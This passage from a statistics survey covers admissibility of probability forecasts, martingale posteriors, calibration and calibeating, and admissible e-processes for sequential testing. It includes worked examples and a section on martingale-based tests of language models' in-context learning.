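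These forecasts are a martingale under one law. If the second toss is fair whatever happened on the first, the expected next forecast after a head is the average of 5/6 and 1/2, which is 2/3, and the calculation after a tail is similar. Whenever the current forecast lies strictly between its two possible successors, some probability of heads makes the expected change zero. Requiring the forecasts to form a martingale under some law is therefore a very weak condition.

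### When losses add up over rounds

The changing priors cause no inadmissibility because the statistician judges each sample size separately. The result is different if she judges by her total loss.

Suppose the forecaster makes one forecast before each of N tosses. A strategy specifies a forecast for every possible history, and its loss is the sum of the N losses, so the whole strategy is a single decision rule. Let Θ be a finite set of values strictly between 0 and 1, and let the loss be squared error or log loss. Both are strictly convex, so she gains nothing by randomising.

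1. An admissible strategy has finite total risk in every state. Under log loss, a forecast of 0 or 1 after any history would make the risk infinite in every state, because every history has positive probability in every state. Always forecasting 1/2 would then dominate.

2. By the theorem for finitely many states, an admissible strategy minimises average total risk under some prior π.

3. The average total risk is a sum over histories. Each term is the prior predictive probability of a history multiplied by the expected loss of the forecast made after it. Since each forecast appears in only one term, the strategy must minimise every term separately.

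4. Every history has positive probability under π, so the forecast after each one is the posterior mean of θ under π.

All the forecasts therefore come from the same prior, and they form a martingale. Under these conditions, self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for admissibility. Suppose θ is either 0.3 or 0.7. A forecaster who always announces 1/2 is self-consistent, but her first forecast is Bayes only for equal prior weights, and after one head those weights give a forecast of 0.58. For two or more rounds, her strategy is therefore not Bayes for any prior, so it is inadmissible.

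If θ can be any number from 0 to 1 and the loss is squared error, the theorem for compact problems again gives a single prior. Some histories may now have probability zero under that prior, and the forecasts there need not be posterior means. Despite this exception, switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior is still inadmissible, because no single prior produces the resulting forecasts. A better strategy uses a Beta(3/4, 3/4) prior both times and forecasts (S + 3/4)/(n + 3/2).

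We compare the two strategies by their risk minus its unavoidable part, θ(1 − θ) per toss. The totals over the two forecasts, made after one toss and after two, are as follows.

| Strategy | Excess risk if θ is 0 or 1 | Excess risk if θ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, then Jeffreys prior | 0.1389 | 0.0833 |
| Beta(3/4, 3/4) prior both times | 0.1359 | 0.0808 |

Both totals are linear functions of θ(1 − θ), so the second strategy has lower risk at every θ. It does not dominate in every round, because after one toss its excess risk at θ = 1/2 is 0.040, compared with 0.028 under the uniform prior. Its lower risk after two tosses more than offsets this difference.

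### Martingale posteriors

Some statisticians use the martingale condition to replace the prior. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, treat uncertainty about a parameter as uncertainty about observations that nobody has yet made. If one could see the entire population, one could compute the parameter exactly. Their method, predictive resampling, has four steps:

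1. State a predictive distribution for the next observation, given any past data.
2. Draw an observation from it, add this to the data, and repeat many times.
3. Compute the parameter from the completed data set.
4. Start again from the real data and repeat the whole simulation. The distribution of the computed parameters is the martingale posterior.

If the predictive distributions come from a prior and a likelihood, a theorem of Joseph Doob implies that the result is the usual posterior. Otherwise, the martingale condition still ensures that the simulated forecasts converge with probability one, because they are bounded martingales. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) applies the method to clustering without a likelihood or a prior.

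A standard example is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) explains that it amounts to resampling from the empirical distribution. It is connected to the Pólya urns that Blackwell and James MacQueen studied in 1973. For a coin, the Bayesian bootstrap is the plug-in rule. After two heads in five tosses, the urn starts with two balls marked heads and three marked tails. Each simulated toss is a random draw from the urn, and the drawn ball goes back with a copy. The proportion of heads converges to a random limit with a Beta(2, 3) distribution.

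If all five observed tosses are tails, every simulated toss is also tails, and the martingale posterior puts all its mass on θ = 0. Yet a coin with θ = 0.3 lands tails five times in a row about 17% of the time. The resampling scheme satisfies the martingale condition, but its forecasts are inadmissible under log loss.

The condition also leaves much of the posterior undetermined. A second paper by Polson and Zantedeschi, *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026), considers components that each fail with the same unknown probability θ, whose posterior mean is 0.1. If θ is certainly 0.1, four components all fail with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. If θ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the mean is the same, but the probability that all four fail is (0.01⁴ + 0.19⁴)/2, or about 0.00065. This probability can be as high as 0.1, when θ is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

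The probability of k failures in a row is the posterior mean of θᵏ. The posterior mean of θ determines this probability only for k = 1. The case k = 2 also requires the posterior variance, and each further increase in k requires one more moment. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that a martingale posterior determines these probabilities for every k if and only if it determines the whole distribution of the limiting parameter.

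This is a limitation of the bare condition more than of the method. Someone who has stated a predictive distribution for every possible history can find the probability of four failures by multiplying four successive forecasts. Polson and Zantedeschi acknowledge that many practical constructions specify the full distribution.

A martingale posterior may not correspond to any prior on θ. For example, the forecaster who moves halfway towards each outcome gives forecasts that depend on the order of the tosses, which a posterior mean for a coin cannot do. Polson and Zantedeschi offer a different example, but it fails. Their forecast starts at 1/2 and moves up after a head or down after a tail, by 1/8 after the first toss, 1/16 after the second, and so on. This is a martingale if the coin is fair. They then let the current forecast be the probability of heads on the next toss, and treat the sequence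 as a martingale under that law too. It is not, because after one head the forecast is 40/64 and the expected next forecast is 41/64.

### Does the Bayes forecast dominate the plug-in forecast?

The same paper contains a stronger claim about admissibility. Suppose the forecaster must give probabilities for a block of two or more future tosses. A plug-in forecast here treats θ as if it were known to equal its posterior mean m, while the Bayes forecast averages over the posterior. After two heads in five tosses, for example, the Jeffreys prior gives m = 5/12. The plug-in probability that the next four tosses are all tails is then 0.116, and the Bayes probability is 0.186. Polson and Zantedeschi claim that the Bayes forecast has strictly lower risk at every θ between 0 and 1, under any strictly proper score. (A score is a loss for probability forecasts, and it is strictly proper if announcing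 the true probabilities is the only way to minimise expected loss.)

The claim is false when there are no data. With a uniform prior, m is 1/2, and the plug-in forecast gives each of the four possible results of two tosses a probability of 1/4. If θ is 1/2, these are the true probabilities, and every other forecast has a higher expected loss, including the Bayes forecast, which gives 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed result. Therefore no rule dominates the plug-in forecast in this case.

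The error is in the last step of the proof. The argument establishes that the Bayes forecast minimises the expected score averaged over the posterior for θ. The last step then takes the strict inequality to hold for each fixed θ, but an inequality between averages over θ need not hold at every θ.

The claim still fails when the forecaster has data. Suppose the forecaster has seen one toss and is scored by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the four probabilities. At θ = 1/2, the risk of the Bayes forecast under the uniform prior is 0.083 above the minimum, compared with 0.059 for the plug-in forecast.

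The plug-in forecast is nevertheless inadmissible under the Brier score once there are data. The risk functions are continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, so every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior. A Bayes forecast treats the future tosses as independent only if the posterior puts all its probability on one value of θ. If the plug-in forecast were Bayes, that value would therefore be 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail. But neither result can rule out a value strictly between 0 and 1, so the value would have to be the same after both.

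The rule derived from a Beta(4/3, 4/3) prior dominates the plug-in forecast. After one toss, this rule gives probability 5/11 to two more results like the first and 2/11 to each of the other three outcomes. Its risk is lower than the plug-in's by 0.023 if θ is 0 or 1 and by 0.003 if θ is 1/2. The difference is linear in θ(1 − θ), so it is also positive for every θ in between. The plug-in forecast is therefore inadmissible here, but the rule that dominates it uses a different prior.

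### Martingale tests of language models

A large language model generates text by repeatedly drawing the next word or word fragment from a predictive distribution, so researchers can apply predictive resampling to it. Several groups have used martingale conditions to test whether such models' predictions are consistent with Bayesian reasoning.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In one experiment they gave each model 50 coin tosses, let it generate 25 or 100 more, and compared the generated sequences with those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 tosses, the models fell outside that range more often. With normally distributed numbers,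 all the models except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. The researchers concluded that the models' learning from examples in the prompt was not Bayesian.

This test requires more than the martingale property proved above. Under any probability law, successive probabilities of one fixed future event form a martingale. So if a model's own law generates the tosses, its implied forecasts for the hundredth toss, for example, are automatically a martingale. Falck and colleagues check whether the next toss and later tosses have the same distribution, which follows if the order of the tosses is irrelevant. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change over time could fail this check.

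Later studies found smaller or shorter-lived violations in other settings. *Position* (2025) examines prior-fitted networks, which learn to make predictions from data simulated under a chosen prior. The average spread of their predictions shrinks slightly over the first few resampling steps, then stabilises. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with earlier answers in view. In the Llama example they describe, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model a few of its own independent answers beforehand reduced the drift.

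Forecasts with less drift were not reliably better. Kim and colleagues report that Llama's accuracy on a test of common-sense questions rose from 50% to 78% when they supplied five such answers. But its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the frequency of correct answers, also rose, from 0.127 to 0.197. They describe the martingale property as only a necessary condition for Bayesian inference.

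He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied how a model's beliefs change as it reasons step by step. A second model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The score is the slope from regressing the change in belief on the initial belief, and it should be zero under the martingale property. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, so higher initial beliefs tended to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for disputes about values.

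A positive slope need not be a mistake. The Bayes martingale property holds on average under the reasoner's own prior predictive law, whereas the regression averages over the questions the researchers chose. If a model's first answers were too cautious for those questions, sound reasoning would make its beliefs more extreme and also produce a positive slope. Such reasoning should also improve accuracy, but He and colleagues found that set-ups with larger scores had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. They did not find this relationship for decisions about academic papers.

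Passing a martingale test does not show that a model's forecasts are admissible, or even sensible. A model that always gives every answer a probability of 1/4 passes. So does one that picks its first answer at random and then repeats it forever, much as the plug-in forecaster expects the first toss to repeat. Failing is more informative if the data really are tosses of one coin. In that case, by the argument about total loss, a forecaster who clearly violates self-consistency is using a dominated strategy, at least when θ has finitely many possible values strictly between 0 and 1.

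A more demanding test is to recover the prior itself. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, train small networks on sequences from a known prior, using total log loss. The Bayes strategy for that prior minimises the average of this loss, so an ideal network would learn it. To find out what a network has learned, they have it generate long sequences and record the proportion of ones in each. For a network trained on coins with a uniform prior and given no earlier tosses, the proportions were close to uniformly distributed. After the network was given 32 tosses with 5 ones, the proportions closely followed the correct posterior, Beta(6, 28).

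Aswadi and colleagues prefer this to comparing predictions, because different posteriors can have the same mean. A network that matched the Bayes forecasts exactly would be admissible, since the uniform prior has full support. A close match does not guarantee admissibility, because if the forecasts depend even slightly on the order of the tosses, averaging them over all orders gives a rule that dominates them. But if the network's average loss under the training prior is within ε of the minimum, no other rule can reduce that average loss by more than ε.

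## Calibration and why it does not characterise admissibility

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her forecasts imply. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Experienced weather forecasters are usually close to calibrated. Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for admissibility, although many people regard it as the least one should expect of a forecaster. Admissible forecasts can even remain miscalibrated forever.

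### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Suppose a forecaster announces probabilities of rain c₁, …, cₜ for t days, and let aₛ be 1 if it rains on day s and 0 otherwise. For each announced value p, let ā(p) be the proportion of rainy days among the days with forecast p. The calibration score is

K = (1/t) Σₛ (cₛ − ā(cₛ))²,

and the forecasts are calibrated if K tends to zero as t grows. If she seldom repeats a forecast exactly, one first groups nearby values, because the frequency of rain on a single day can only be 0 or 1.

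In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give an example in which it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. A forecaster who announces a rain probability of 1 on odd days and 0 on even days is calibrated, and so is one who always announces 1/2.

Self-consistency depends only on the forecasts, unlike calibration, which also depends on the outcomes. A constant forecast of a 0.3 chance of rain is self-consistent whatever the weather, but it is calibrated only if it rains on 30% of days. The forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0, … are calibrated in the example but not self-consistent, because the forecaster knows that tomorrow's forecast will differ from today's.

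### Dawid's theorem

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a Bayesian assigns probability 1 to being calibrated. His forecaster has a joint probability distribution for the weather on all future days. Each day she learns whether it rained and then announces her conditional probability of rain for the next day.

We can test a forecaster's calibration on the days selected by any rule that uses only information available the day before. The rule might select days when the forecast probability of rain is between 0.29 and 0.31, or days that follow a rainy day. If the rule selects infinitely many days, then under the forecaster's own probability distribution, the difference between the frequency of rain and the average forecast on those days tends to zero with probability one.

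1. Let eⱼ be the outcome minus the forecast on the j-th selected day. Under her distribution, its expected value given the past is zero, and its variance is at most 1/4.

2. The sums e₁ + e₂/2 + … + eₖ/k therefore form a martingale. Their variance is at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/4 = π²/24.

3. A martingale with bounded variance converges with probability one. By a result called Kronecker's lemma, the average (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k then tends to zero. This average is the frequency of rain minus the average forecast.

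The proof of this theorem does not need self-consistency, although Polson and Zantedeschi describe it as the central property. The martingale in the proof is built from weighted errors, and the forecasts need not form a martingale. For example, someone who plans to announce a 0.9 probability of rain on odd days and 0.1 on even days is not self-consistent. But if rain has the probabilities she announces, her errors have mean zero, so she is certain of being calibrated. The same is true of any method of forecasting from the past.

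Dawid was troubled that a coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated, since real forecasters often are. If she noticed that it rained on only 20% of the days with forecast 0.3, and began to announce 0.2 on such days, she would depart from her own distribution. In a published comment, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is a mild requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd day and on no even day is coherent, although others will expect her to be proved wrong soon. He also pointed out that anyone who has specified a full distribution has already decided how to respond to every possible record.

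The theorem requires feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reports that without feedback, a forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events (events whose order is irrelevant to her) only if she regards them as independent. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and she must forecast 1,000 tosses without seeing any results. She forecasts 0.5 every time but expects the frequency of heads to be near 0.3 or 0.7.

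### A calibrated forecast that is inadmissible

The probability of rain is 0.9 on half of all days, chosen at random, and 0.1 on the other half. An indicator light is red when the probability is 0.9 and green when it is 0.1. The forecaster knows this but always announces 0.5.

She is calibrated, because it rains on half of all days. Her log loss is log 2, or 0.693, every day. A forecaster who announces 0.9 when the light is red and 0.1 when it is green is also calibrated, and her expected log loss is

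−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325.

The parameter space has only one state here, so the second rule dominates the constant forecast. A test restricted to red days would show that the constant forecast is miscalibrated on those days, since it rains on 90% of them. Ordinary calibration groups days only by the forecast, so it does not detect this.

Suppose the light may be wired the wrong way round, so that there are two states. The forecaster must make a single forecast with no earlier data about the wiring. Trusting the light gives an expected loss of 0.325 if the wiring is correct and 2.083 if it is reversed. Announcing 0.5 gives 0.693 in both states. If the two wirings are equally likely, the probability of rain is 0.5 whatever the colour of the light. The forecast 0.5 is therefore the Bayes forecast for a full-support prior, and it is admissible. The forecast and its calibration are the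 same as before, but the parameter space is larger.

The constant forecast is inadmissible again if she forecasts on two days and her losses are added together. Suppose the light is red on the first day and it rains. Starting from equal chances, she should now give the correct wiring a probability of 0.9, and the probability of rain on another red day is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A forecaster who announces 0.5 on the first day and then 0.82 or 0.18, as the evidence indicates, has an expected loss of 0.471 on the second day under either wiring, so her strategy dominates announcing 0.5 on both days.

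### An admissible forecast that is never calibrated

A coin's probability of heads, θ, belongs to a set that contains 0.3 and 0.7. A forecaster announces 0.3 before every toss, regardless of earlier results. This constant forecast is admissible under log loss with any amount of data, for the same reason that a constant estimate of a normal mean is admissible under squared error. If θ = 0.3, the forecast 0.3 has an expected log loss of 0.611, and every other forecast, randomised or not, has a higher expected loss. A rule that dominated the constant forecast would therefore have to announce 0.3 after every sequence of tosses possible when θ = 0.3. Every finite sequence is possible, so that rule would be the constant forecast itself.

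The same proof works for squared error, and for the total loss over any number of tosses. Polson and Zantedeschi calculate the constant forecast's expected loss when θ is 0.7. It is −0.7 log 0.3 − 0.3 log 0.7 = 0.950 per toss, while a forecaster who knew θ would lose 0.611. The difference of 0.339 does not shrink with more tosses, because the constant forecast does not respond to the results. The coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the calibration score tends to (0.3 − 0.7)² = 0.16.

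A forecaster whose prior puts all its mass on θ = 0.3 is certain, by Dawid's theorem, of being calibrated. Giving θ = 0.7 even a tiny prior probability would lead to very different forecasts. If that probability is one in a million, she gives every sequence of outcomes at least a millionth of the probability it has when θ = 0.7. When θ is in fact 0.7, her total log loss therefore exceeds that of someone who knew θ by at most log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, however long the sequence. The expected excess loss of the constant forecast 0.3 passes this figure after 41 tosses.

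More generally, Dawid explains that, under weak regularity conditions, a prior with full support on a model that includes the true law leads to calibrated forecasts in the long run. With limited data, being right on average over the prior conflicts with being right on average in each state. The theorem on unbiased Bayes estimates implies that a forecast can have both kinds of calibration only if the data reveal θ exactly.

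### Calibration and refinement

In 1983 Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg described how to split any proper score (one for which no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability) into two parts. This split was already known for squared error.

Write L(q, p) for the expected loss of the forecast p when the event has probability q. On the days with forecast p, the average loss is L(ā, p), where ā is the frequency of the event on those days. This equals

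[L(ā, p) − L(ā, ā)] + L(ā, ā).

Averaging the bracket over all days gives the calibration term, which is never negative and is zero if every forecast equals its frequency. Averaging L(ā, ā) gives the refinement term, which is small if the forecaster sorts the days into groups that are nearly all wet or nearly all dry. Under squared error, the calibration term is the score K, and the refinement term is the average of ā(1 − ā).

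The split for the example with the indicator light, correctly wired and under log loss, is as follows.

| Forecast | Calibration term | Refinement term | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 on red, 0.1 on green | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 on red, 0.2 on green | 0.037 | 0.325 | 0.362 |
| 0.1 on red, 0.9 on green | 1.758 | 0.325 | 2.083 |

The forecaster who announces 0.8 and 0.2 is miscalibrated because she is too cautious, but her loss is little more than half that of the calibrated constant forecast.

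Relabelling a forecast means replacing every occurrence of an announced value with the same new value. Under every proper score, the best replacement for p is the frequency ā(p). The refinement term is therefore the lowest average loss that relabelling can achieve, and no relabelling can improve a calibrated forecast.

Admissibility instead compares a forecast with rival rules, which can use information that the forecast ignores. A rule that uses the colour of the light, for example, can dominate the calibrated forecast 0.5. But a rival's relabelling must be fixed before the state is known. Changing the constant forecast from 0.3 to 0.7 would remove the calibration term of 0.339 if θ is 0.7 and add the same amount if θ is 0.3. The constant forecast 0.3 is therefore miscalibrated in one state without being dominated.

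Even among calibrated forecasters, the ranking can depend on the loss. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) compares two forecasters over ten days, five of which are rainy. The first announces 0.2 on five days and 0.8 on the other five. The second announces 0.5 on six days, 0 on two and 1 on two. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the lower average squared error, 0.15 against 0.16, but the first does better under another proper score, the spherical score. A walker who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 also does better with the first forecaster, making the wrong choice on two of the ten days rather than three.

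One calibrated forecaster is at least as good as another under every proper score if the first's forecasts can be randomised to produce the second's. DeGroot and Fienberg linked this ordering to Blackwell's comparison of experiments. In the ten-day example, neither forecaster's forecasts can be randomised to produce the other's.

### Calibration without knowledge of the weather

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, who chooses the weather. If the forecaster may not randomise, Nature can always prevent calibration by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. The frequency of rain is then 1 for every forecast below 1/2 and 0 for every other forecast, so the calibration error K is at least 1/4. Oakes (1985) gave a version with random weather, in which the probability of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it.

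Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can make her forecasts match the observed frequencies as closely as she likes, for any sequence of weather. This holds even if an adversary who knows her method and the whole past chooses each day's weather, as long as the adversary chooses without seeing that day's random draw.

A simple method of this kind uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. For each value, the forecaster tracks the error so far, which is the frequency of rain on days with that forecast minus the forecast. If some value is unused or has no error, she announces it. Otherwise the error at 0 is positive and the error at 1 is negative, so there are two neighbouring values with a positive error at the lower one and a negative error at the upper one. She chooses between these at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.

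For example, suppose it has rained on 45% of the days with forecast 0.4 and on 40% of the days with forecast 0.5. The errors are 0.05 and −0.10, so she announces 0.4 with probability 2/3 and 0.5 with probability 1/3. A new day increases a squared error if it pushes the error further in the direction it already has. To a first approximation, the expected push is proportional to

- 2/3 × 0.05 × 0.6 − 1/3 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.0033 if it rains;
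- −2/3 × 0.05 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.0033 if it stays dry.

The two are equal, so Nature's choice makes no difference. A finer grid makes both smaller. Foster and Hart bound the expected calibration score of a procedure on a grid by the square of the grid spacing plus a term that shrinks like (log t)/t.

Mannor and Stoltz's *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (2010) derives the theorem in a few lines from Blackwell's approachability theorem. The payoff is a vector with one entry for each forecast on the grid. Each day, the entry for the announced forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, and the other entries are zero. The forecaster wants to steer the average payoff into a small convex set around zero. By Blackwell's theorem, she can do so if, for every probability q of rain, some forecast has an expected payoff in that set. The grid value nearest to q is such a forecast.

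These methods require no knowledge of meteorology, so a calibrated record does not show that a forecaster has any. In the example with the indicator light, a forecaster who used such a method and ignored the light would eventually announce values near 0.5. She would be calibrated but would lose about 0.693 a day instead of 0.325.

Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging expertise by average squared error, which includes the refinement term. They also give a procedure, "calibeating", that removes miscalibration without losing expertise. It replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. For any sequence of outcomes, the average squared error of the new forecasts is at most the refinement term of the old ones, plus an amount that tends to zero. If it rains only on odd days and a forecaster announces 0.75 on odd days and 0.25 on even days, the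 replacements soon become 1 and 0.

This does not contradict the admissibility of the constant forecast 0.3. Applied to that forecast, the method gives the plug-in rule S/n. If θ is 0.7, the plug-in rule lowers the average squared error by nearly 0.16 in the long run. If θ is 0.3, it raises the expected squared error after n tosses by 0.21/n. Over N tosses these increases add up to about 0.21 log N, so the average increase per toss is negligible for large N. But the total risk at θ = 0.3 is higher under the plug-in rule, so the plug-in rule does not dominate the constant forecast.

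### Calibration for decision makers

A person who acts on forecasts cares about the losses from her own decisions. Any decision problem defines a proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were correct.

Forecasts with a low squared error can still lead to bad decisions. Foster and Hart consider weather that alternates between dry and wet, starting with a dry day, and a forecaster who announces 1/2 on the first day and, on each later day, the frequency of rain so far. Her forecast is 1/2 on every dry day and below 1/2 on every wet day. A walker who carries an umbrella when the forecast is at least 1/2 is therefore wrong every day. If he always carried it, he would be wrong on only half of the days.

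In *U-Calibration* (2023), Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a measure for forecasts whose users' decision problems are unknown. A user's regret is the total loss from following the forecasts minus that from the best constant forecast in hindsight. The U-calibration score is the largest regret under any proper loss within fixed bounds. They prove that every user's average regret vanishes if and only if this score grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Calibrated forecasts meet this condition, but no method can keep total calibration error to order √T on every sequence. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised method whose expected U-calibration score is of order √T.

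For some losses, regret can be much smaller than √T. For example, the running frequency has regret of order log T under squared error. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) examines whether one method can achieve the best rate for every proper loss at once.

Foster and Hart use a more demanding definition of regret, which compares the user's decisions with the best function from forecasts to actions in hindsight. This regret equals the calibration term of the score derived from the user's decision problem. Forecasts are therefore calibrated for all bounded proper scores if and only if no user with bounded losses has regret in the long run. Ordinary calibration guarantees both, because the calibration term of a score bounded by M is at most M√K.

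The counterexamples to calibration also apply to these measures. When the light is correctly wired, always announcing 0.5 has no long-run regret under either definition, but another rule dominates it. Always announcing 0.3 for a coin with θ = 0.7 has a regret of 0.16 per toss under squared error but is admissible.

Foster and Hart's results for bounded scores do not apply to log loss. This matters for the plug-in rule for a coin, which forecasts S/n. Since S/n tends to θ, the forecasts are calibrated in the long run, and users with bounded losses have no long-run regret. But the rule's risk under log loss is infinite for every θ strictly between 0 and 1, as shown above.

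## Sequential tests and prediction sets: admissibility under other criteria

In sequential testing, the statistician watches the data arrive and may stop at any time. Here a martingale condition determines which measures of evidence against a single hypothesis are admissible, although such a condition does not determine which forecasts are.

### Evidence that allows for early stopping

Suppose a statistician tests at the 5% level whether a coin is fair. If she fixes the sample size in advance, she rejects a fair coin in about 5% of samples. If she tests repeatedly as she collects data and stops at the first significant result, she rejects a fair coin far more often. By the law of the iterated logarithm, she is certain to reject eventually if she tests after every toss and sets no limit on the number of tosses.

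An e-process avoids this problem. It is a sequence of nonnegative numbers E₀ = 1, E₁, E₂, …, each computed from the data so far, with

E[E_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ if the null is true.

A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only the data seen up to then. One can think of Eₜ as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null at odds that are fair if the null is true. For example, her bet might multiply her capital by 1.4 after heads and by 0.6 after tails, which averages to 1 if the coin is fair. Her capital is the likelihood ratio of a coin with θ = 0.7 against a fair one.

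By Ville's inequality, if the null is true, the probability that Eₜ ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove this, we stop the process when it first reaches 1/α, or at time n if that comes first. Its expected value when stopped is at most 1 and at least 1/α times the probability that it has reached 1/α by time n, so this probability is at most α for every n. A statistician who rejects when Eₜ reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true null, however often she checks the data.

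Polson and Zantedeschi simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin 10,000 times. Their e-process was the likelihood ratio of the Jeffreys forecaster's law against the null, and it reached 20, the threshold for rejection, in 3.1% of the runs. An ordinary 5% test applied after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses rejected at least once in 16.5% of the runs. About half of the e-process's false rejections come from runs that begin with seven identical tosses, which have a probability of 1.6% and take the process to 26.8.

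### Why the admissible e-processes are martingales

One e-process dominates another if, under every distribution in the null, it is at least as large at every time with probability one, and under at least one of those distributions, it has a positive probability of being strictly larger at some time. This order compares the processes path by path, without a loss function or an alternative hypothesis.

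In *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020), Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues proved that if the null contains a single distribution, the admissible e-processes are exactly the nonnegative martingales under it that start at 1. Such a martingale is admissible because its expected value is 1 at every time. A process that was never lower and sometimes higher would at some time have an expected value above 1, so it would not be an e-process.

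The other direction starts with a process that loses value on average. If the gambler also pays a fee of 1% of her capital at each toss, her capital after 100 tosses is 37% of the likelihood ratio, so the ratio must be 54.6 for her capital to reach 20. The process without the fee dominates hers. In general, if a process never rises on average, adding back each expected loss as it occurs gives a martingale that is never below the original.

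An e-process may also rise on average at some times. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1, 1, … is an e-process because its value is at most 1 whenever one stops, but it always rises at the second step. The general proof therefore first replaces the process with its Snell envelope.

1. Let Lₜ be the highest expected value that the gambler can achieve, given the first t observations, by stopping now or later. Stopping now gives Eₜ, so Lₜ ≥ Eₜ. Also L₀ = 1, because no stopping time has an expected value above 1.

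2. L never rises on average. Anything the gambler can achieve by waiting one more step is already among her options now.

3. Adding back the expected losses of L gives a martingale M that starts at 1, with Mₜ ≥ Lₜ ≥ Eₜ at every time.

4. By Doob's optional stopping theorem, M is an e-process. If E is not the same process as M, then M dominates it.

The martingale condition works here because it refers to the null distribution, which also defines the constraint. The constraint caps an e-process's expected value under the null at 1, and an e-process is admissible if its expected value never falls below that cap. A forecaster's risk, however, depends on states of the world to which her own predictive distribution may give no weight.

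Admissibility is still a weak requirement. The constant process Eₜ = 1 is a martingale, so it is admissible, although it never rejects the null. Ramdas and colleagues show that every nonnegative martingale starting at 1 is the likelihood ratio of some alternative distribution against the null. Choosing an admissible e-process therefore means choosing an alternative, much as choosing a Bayes rule means choosing a prior, and a poor choice is still admissible. Suppose the gambler bets according to the plug-in forecasts S/n, starting from 1/2. After the first toss she bets everything on the same result again, so her capital doubles with each repeat, then drops to zero at the first change and stays there. Her e-process is admissible even though her forecasts are inadmissible under log loss.

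If the statistician only wants to decide whether to reject at the 5% level, any value above 20 is wasted too. Ramdas and colleagues prove that a sequential test of a single distribution is admissible if and only if it rejects when some martingale reaches 1/α, and that martingale never exceeds 1/α and ends at zero if it doesn't reach it. For a fair coin, the gambler can start with 1 and bet one unit on heads at every toss until she has 0 or 20. She reaches 20 with probability exactly 1/20.

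### When the null contains many distributions

Suppose the null is that the probability of heads is at most 0.5. The process that multiplies by 1.4 after heads and by 0.6 after tails is still an e-process, but it is no longer a martingale under every distribution in the null. If the probability of heads is 0.3, for example, the average factor is 0.84 rather than 1. The process is still admissible, because a process that dominated it would also be higher with positive probability for a fair coin, where its expected value is already 1, the most an e-process allows. So being a martingale under every null distribution is sufficient but not necessary for admissibility.

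Ramdas and colleagues also give a necessary condition for an e-process to be admissible. If a single reference distribution gives positive probability to every event that is possible under the null by some finite time, an admissible e-process must be the lower envelope of a family of martingales, one for each null distribution. This condition is not sufficient. In one of their examples, the observations are independent standard normal under both null distributions, which differ only in a nuisance variable. With Sₜ for the sum of the first t observations, exp(Sₜ − t/2) and exp(−Sₜ − t/2) are martingales under both distributions. Their minimum, exp(−|Sₜ| − t/2), is below 1 from the first observation on, so the constant process 1 dominates it.

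Under the same assumption about a reference distribution, every inadmissible e-process is dominated by an admissible one, so the admissible e-processes form a complete class.

The theory has also improved an existing test of whether observations are symmetric about zero. The test used a process that is multiplied by exp(x − x²/2) after each observation x. For x = 1 and x = −1, the factors are 1.649 and 0.223, with an average of 0.936. Raising the lower factor to 0.351 brings the average to 1. Ramdas and colleagues correct the factor for every negative x in the same way. The resulting process is a martingale under every symmetric distribution and dominates the older one.

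### Losses chosen after seeing the data

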